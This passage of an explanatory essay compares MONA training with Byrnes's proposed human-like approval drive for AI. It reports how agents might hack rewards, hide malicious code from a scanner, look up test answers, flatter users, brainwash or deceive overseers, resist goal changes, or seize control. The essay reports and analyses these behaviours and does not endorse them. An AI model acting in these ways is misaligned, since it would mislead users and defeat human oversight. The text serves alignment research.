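A MONA agent can outperform its overseer, because judging a plan is often easier than thinking of it. But training will not lead it to a brilliant plan whose early steps look pointless. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant, so a MONA agent would probably never learn such a move.

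In Go, this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. The loss may be worth accepting when a high score could come from either a brilliant plan or a clever way to corrupt the score. For the systems of early 2025, the researchers thought it better to watch for hacks and fix them than to use MONA. They wanted to develop MONA in advance for systems whose plans people cannot reliably check.

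They also warn against training an agent to satisfy a weak monitor in the meantime. For example, a company might penalise an agent whenever a scanner finds malicious code in its emails. If sending the code still earns money, ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, and the penalty would then have made the behaviour harder to detect. A MONA agent would have no such reason to compress the code, because compression would not make the step look better to the overseer.

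MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, an agent could write a program that looks up the expected answers to its tests. Flattery like GPT-4o's can also please a user in a single reply. A designer can divide the task into smaller steps, but each must be small enough for the overseer to judge, which might mean very small steps for a very capable agent.

Using outcomes to discourage flattery may also conflict with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Liang and colleagues to show raters the simulated consequences of advice before they rate it, which could help them see when a pleasant answer was bad advice. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction has a similar aim. But both bring outcomes back into the reward, and the agent could learn to manipulate those outcomes over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues would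 rather keep outcomes out of the reward and use other methods to help the overseer recognise flattery.

### Judging a plan through someone else's eyes

Byrnes (2026) takes up Christiano's idea in a different form in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. Byrnes works on the safety of a hypothetical "brain-like" AI, which would learn and plan much as the human brain does. He rejects the method Christiano later proposed for building approval-directed agents because he doubts it could produce a very powerful AI. But he suggests that human pride may already work in a way similar to Christiano's original idea.

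He describes a man called Alex who admires an honest person, also called Hugh. Alex would love Hugh's approval, and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. If the trick worked, Hugh would later be pleased. But while Alex is still considering the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. This makes the plan feel bad, so Alex is less likely to carry it out.

Byrnes takes the comparison from the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that maximises the output of its scoring rule may rewrite the rule to give higher scores. If it instead uses its current rule to judge the plan to rewrite it, the plan usually scores badly. Similarly, an agent that maximises a person's approval may deceive or brainwash that person, unless it judges the plan by what the person would think of it now.

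Making approval an agent's aim affects how it responds to correction as well as how honest it is. An agent that only wants to cure cancer has a reason to resist a change of goal, because cancer is more likely to be cured if the agent keeps trying. Byrnes argued in 2025 that people are less attached to their goals, because the goals they want to have depend largely on what their friends and heroes would admire. People whose friends and heroes admire listening to criticism can take pride in changing their minds. The same drive for approval makes it natural to stop helping someone in a way they dislike.

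The argument depends on whom the person admires. Someone whose heroes never back down may be proud of refusing correction.

### What programmers would have to write

Byrnes doubts that an ordinary reward button would create this kind of pride. If a programmer rewards a robot whenever it appears to follow the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want people to notice it following them. It could then break the rules in secret. An approval drive would need a reward function that responds to the agent's thoughts about other people, so that a dishonest plan could feel bad even if nobody would discover it.

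Byrnes (July 2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, divides the work into three parts:

- The program has to find the agent's concepts of human feelings. The agent might have similar feelings itself, or programmers might let it learn from videos of people and then locate the concepts inside it. Byrnes leans towards the second option, but knows of no detailed model of human emotions to guide the search.
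- The agent has to use those concepts when it meets or thinks about people. Byrnes would have the program detect faces and speech, and make paying attention to people rewarding.
- Those thoughts have to produce reward. The agent would talk to real people, who might ask it to solve a problem and say "great!" when it did. Programmers could use video recognition to choose whose approval counts.

Byrnes would combine this approval drive with Sympathy Reward, his term for a drive to make others feel good. On its own, sympathy might lead a powerful AI to keep everyone permanently drugged. He hopes the approval drive would counteract this by making the agent respect what people want for themselves. He would leave out spite, or keep it very weak.

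### Would the drive survive in a powerful machine?

After Byrnes described the approval drive in 2025, a reader objected that the drive works in people partly because they cannot rewrite their own minds or easily fool everyone else, and that a powerful AI might do both. Byrnes replied that he had similar concerns and did not know whether the drive would work in a machine.

Byrnes returns to the problem of deception in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. When tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him. If fear of exposure keeps people honest, the drive could fail in an AI that can lie with almost no risk. But Byrnes noticed that he worries about being caught even when the other person would hardly mind the lie, and that he readily annoys people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. He concludes that his pride in being honest matters more than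 the fear. This conclusion rests on one person's introspection. He also expects such pride to survive a large imbalance of power only if programmers set up the drive in the right way.

Imagining Hugh's present reaction could also protect the approval signal from tampering, since Hugh would presumably object to being brainwashed. But the agent has only its own version of Hugh, and Demski had pointed out that a learned substitute can differ from the real person and may not help in judging ideas that person does not understand. A reader of the 2026 essay added that no feedback corrects imagined approval if it drifts away from what is good. Byrnes answered that he was studying a motive, not proposing a plan. He argued that some people clearly have this motive, since they sometimes stand by their principles even when they expect everyone they care about to despise them for it.

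Feedback from real people would not completely solve this problem. If programmers keep updating the agent's sense of what is good, it may eventually find situations in which people approve of the wrong things. If they stop, what the agent has learned to value may lose its original meaning as the agent's understanding changes. In a simple version of this choice, Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents ended up in endless rallies when the comparisons stopped. Byrnes finds both options uncomfortable but leans towards continuing the updates.

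The agent might also not count humans among those whose opinion matters. One reader compared this to how people notice what animals want but don't treat it as a serious guide to behaviour. Another suggested that many copies of an AI might come to seek one another's approval, and their values could then drift together. Byrnes suggests choosing whose approval counts, which is a partial answer. He points out that parents have no such control over whom their teenagers admire.

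But he still lists this as one of his main worries. People can stop caring about someone whose suffering or disapproval pains them, and an AI might do the same. Detectors that are too broad would cause the opposite problem, and the AI would spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

### Byrnes's position in July 2026

By July 2026, Byrnes had become more sceptical of approval from particular people as the main source of good behaviour. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he argues that an AI that wants immediate approval will flatter people, while one that wants their eventual approval may brainwash them. Giving an AI pride in being helpful does not solve these problems, because many people think it is unhelpful to keep arguing with someone who is wrong.

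Byrnes describes two routes by which a man called Bob might become a proud wine expert. In the "person-first" route, Bob's friends admire wine experts, so he becomes one to impress them. In the "desire-first" route, Bob loves wine, comes to admire others who love it, and then takes pride in being like them.

On the person-first route, an AI that seeks Hugh's approval may learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because Hugh can react only to what he sees. Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first route. He would make the AI dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things, and hopes its social drives would turn this into pride in finding and sharing the truth. He thinks his own honesty developed this way, but is unsure how the mechanism works.

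The result would be what Byrnes calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", an AI that would study the dangers of more powerful AI, tell people what it thought even if they did not want to hear it, and leave the decisions to them. He would still include approval from real people, partly because he associates it with respect for what others want. This was his favourite plan at the time, although he wrote "I hate it and expect it to fail". People might ignore the advice, or the AI might care so much about the future that it took control.

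### Whose approval, and when

MONA and Byrnes's proposal try in different ways to stop an agent from manipulating people to gain later approval.

| | MONA | Byrnes's approval drive |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | An overseer, who may be a person or a program | People the agent admires, initially chosen by programmers |
| How far ahead the agent looks | One step in the basic version | As far as its plans go |
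| What discourages a harmful plan | Training gives no credit for later rewards | The agent dislikes imagining what those people would think of it |
| Whether imagined approval is rewarding | No | Yes |
| Evidence | Experiments in three small environments | Observations of people |

Christiano's Arthur falls between them. He chooses actions by predicting how Hugh would rate them, so imagined approval guides him, but he does not need to find it rewarding. If Hugh's actual rating differs, Arthur can correct his prediction.

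An agent with Byrnes's drive would enjoy imagining that Hugh is impressed, so it might prefer a flattering picture of Hugh's opinion to an accurate one. Byrnes describes a similar habit in people, who may wrongly persuade themselves that others think well of them. This may be another reason to give the agent a separate dislike of being confused or wrong, though it could be wrong about Hugh without feeling confused.
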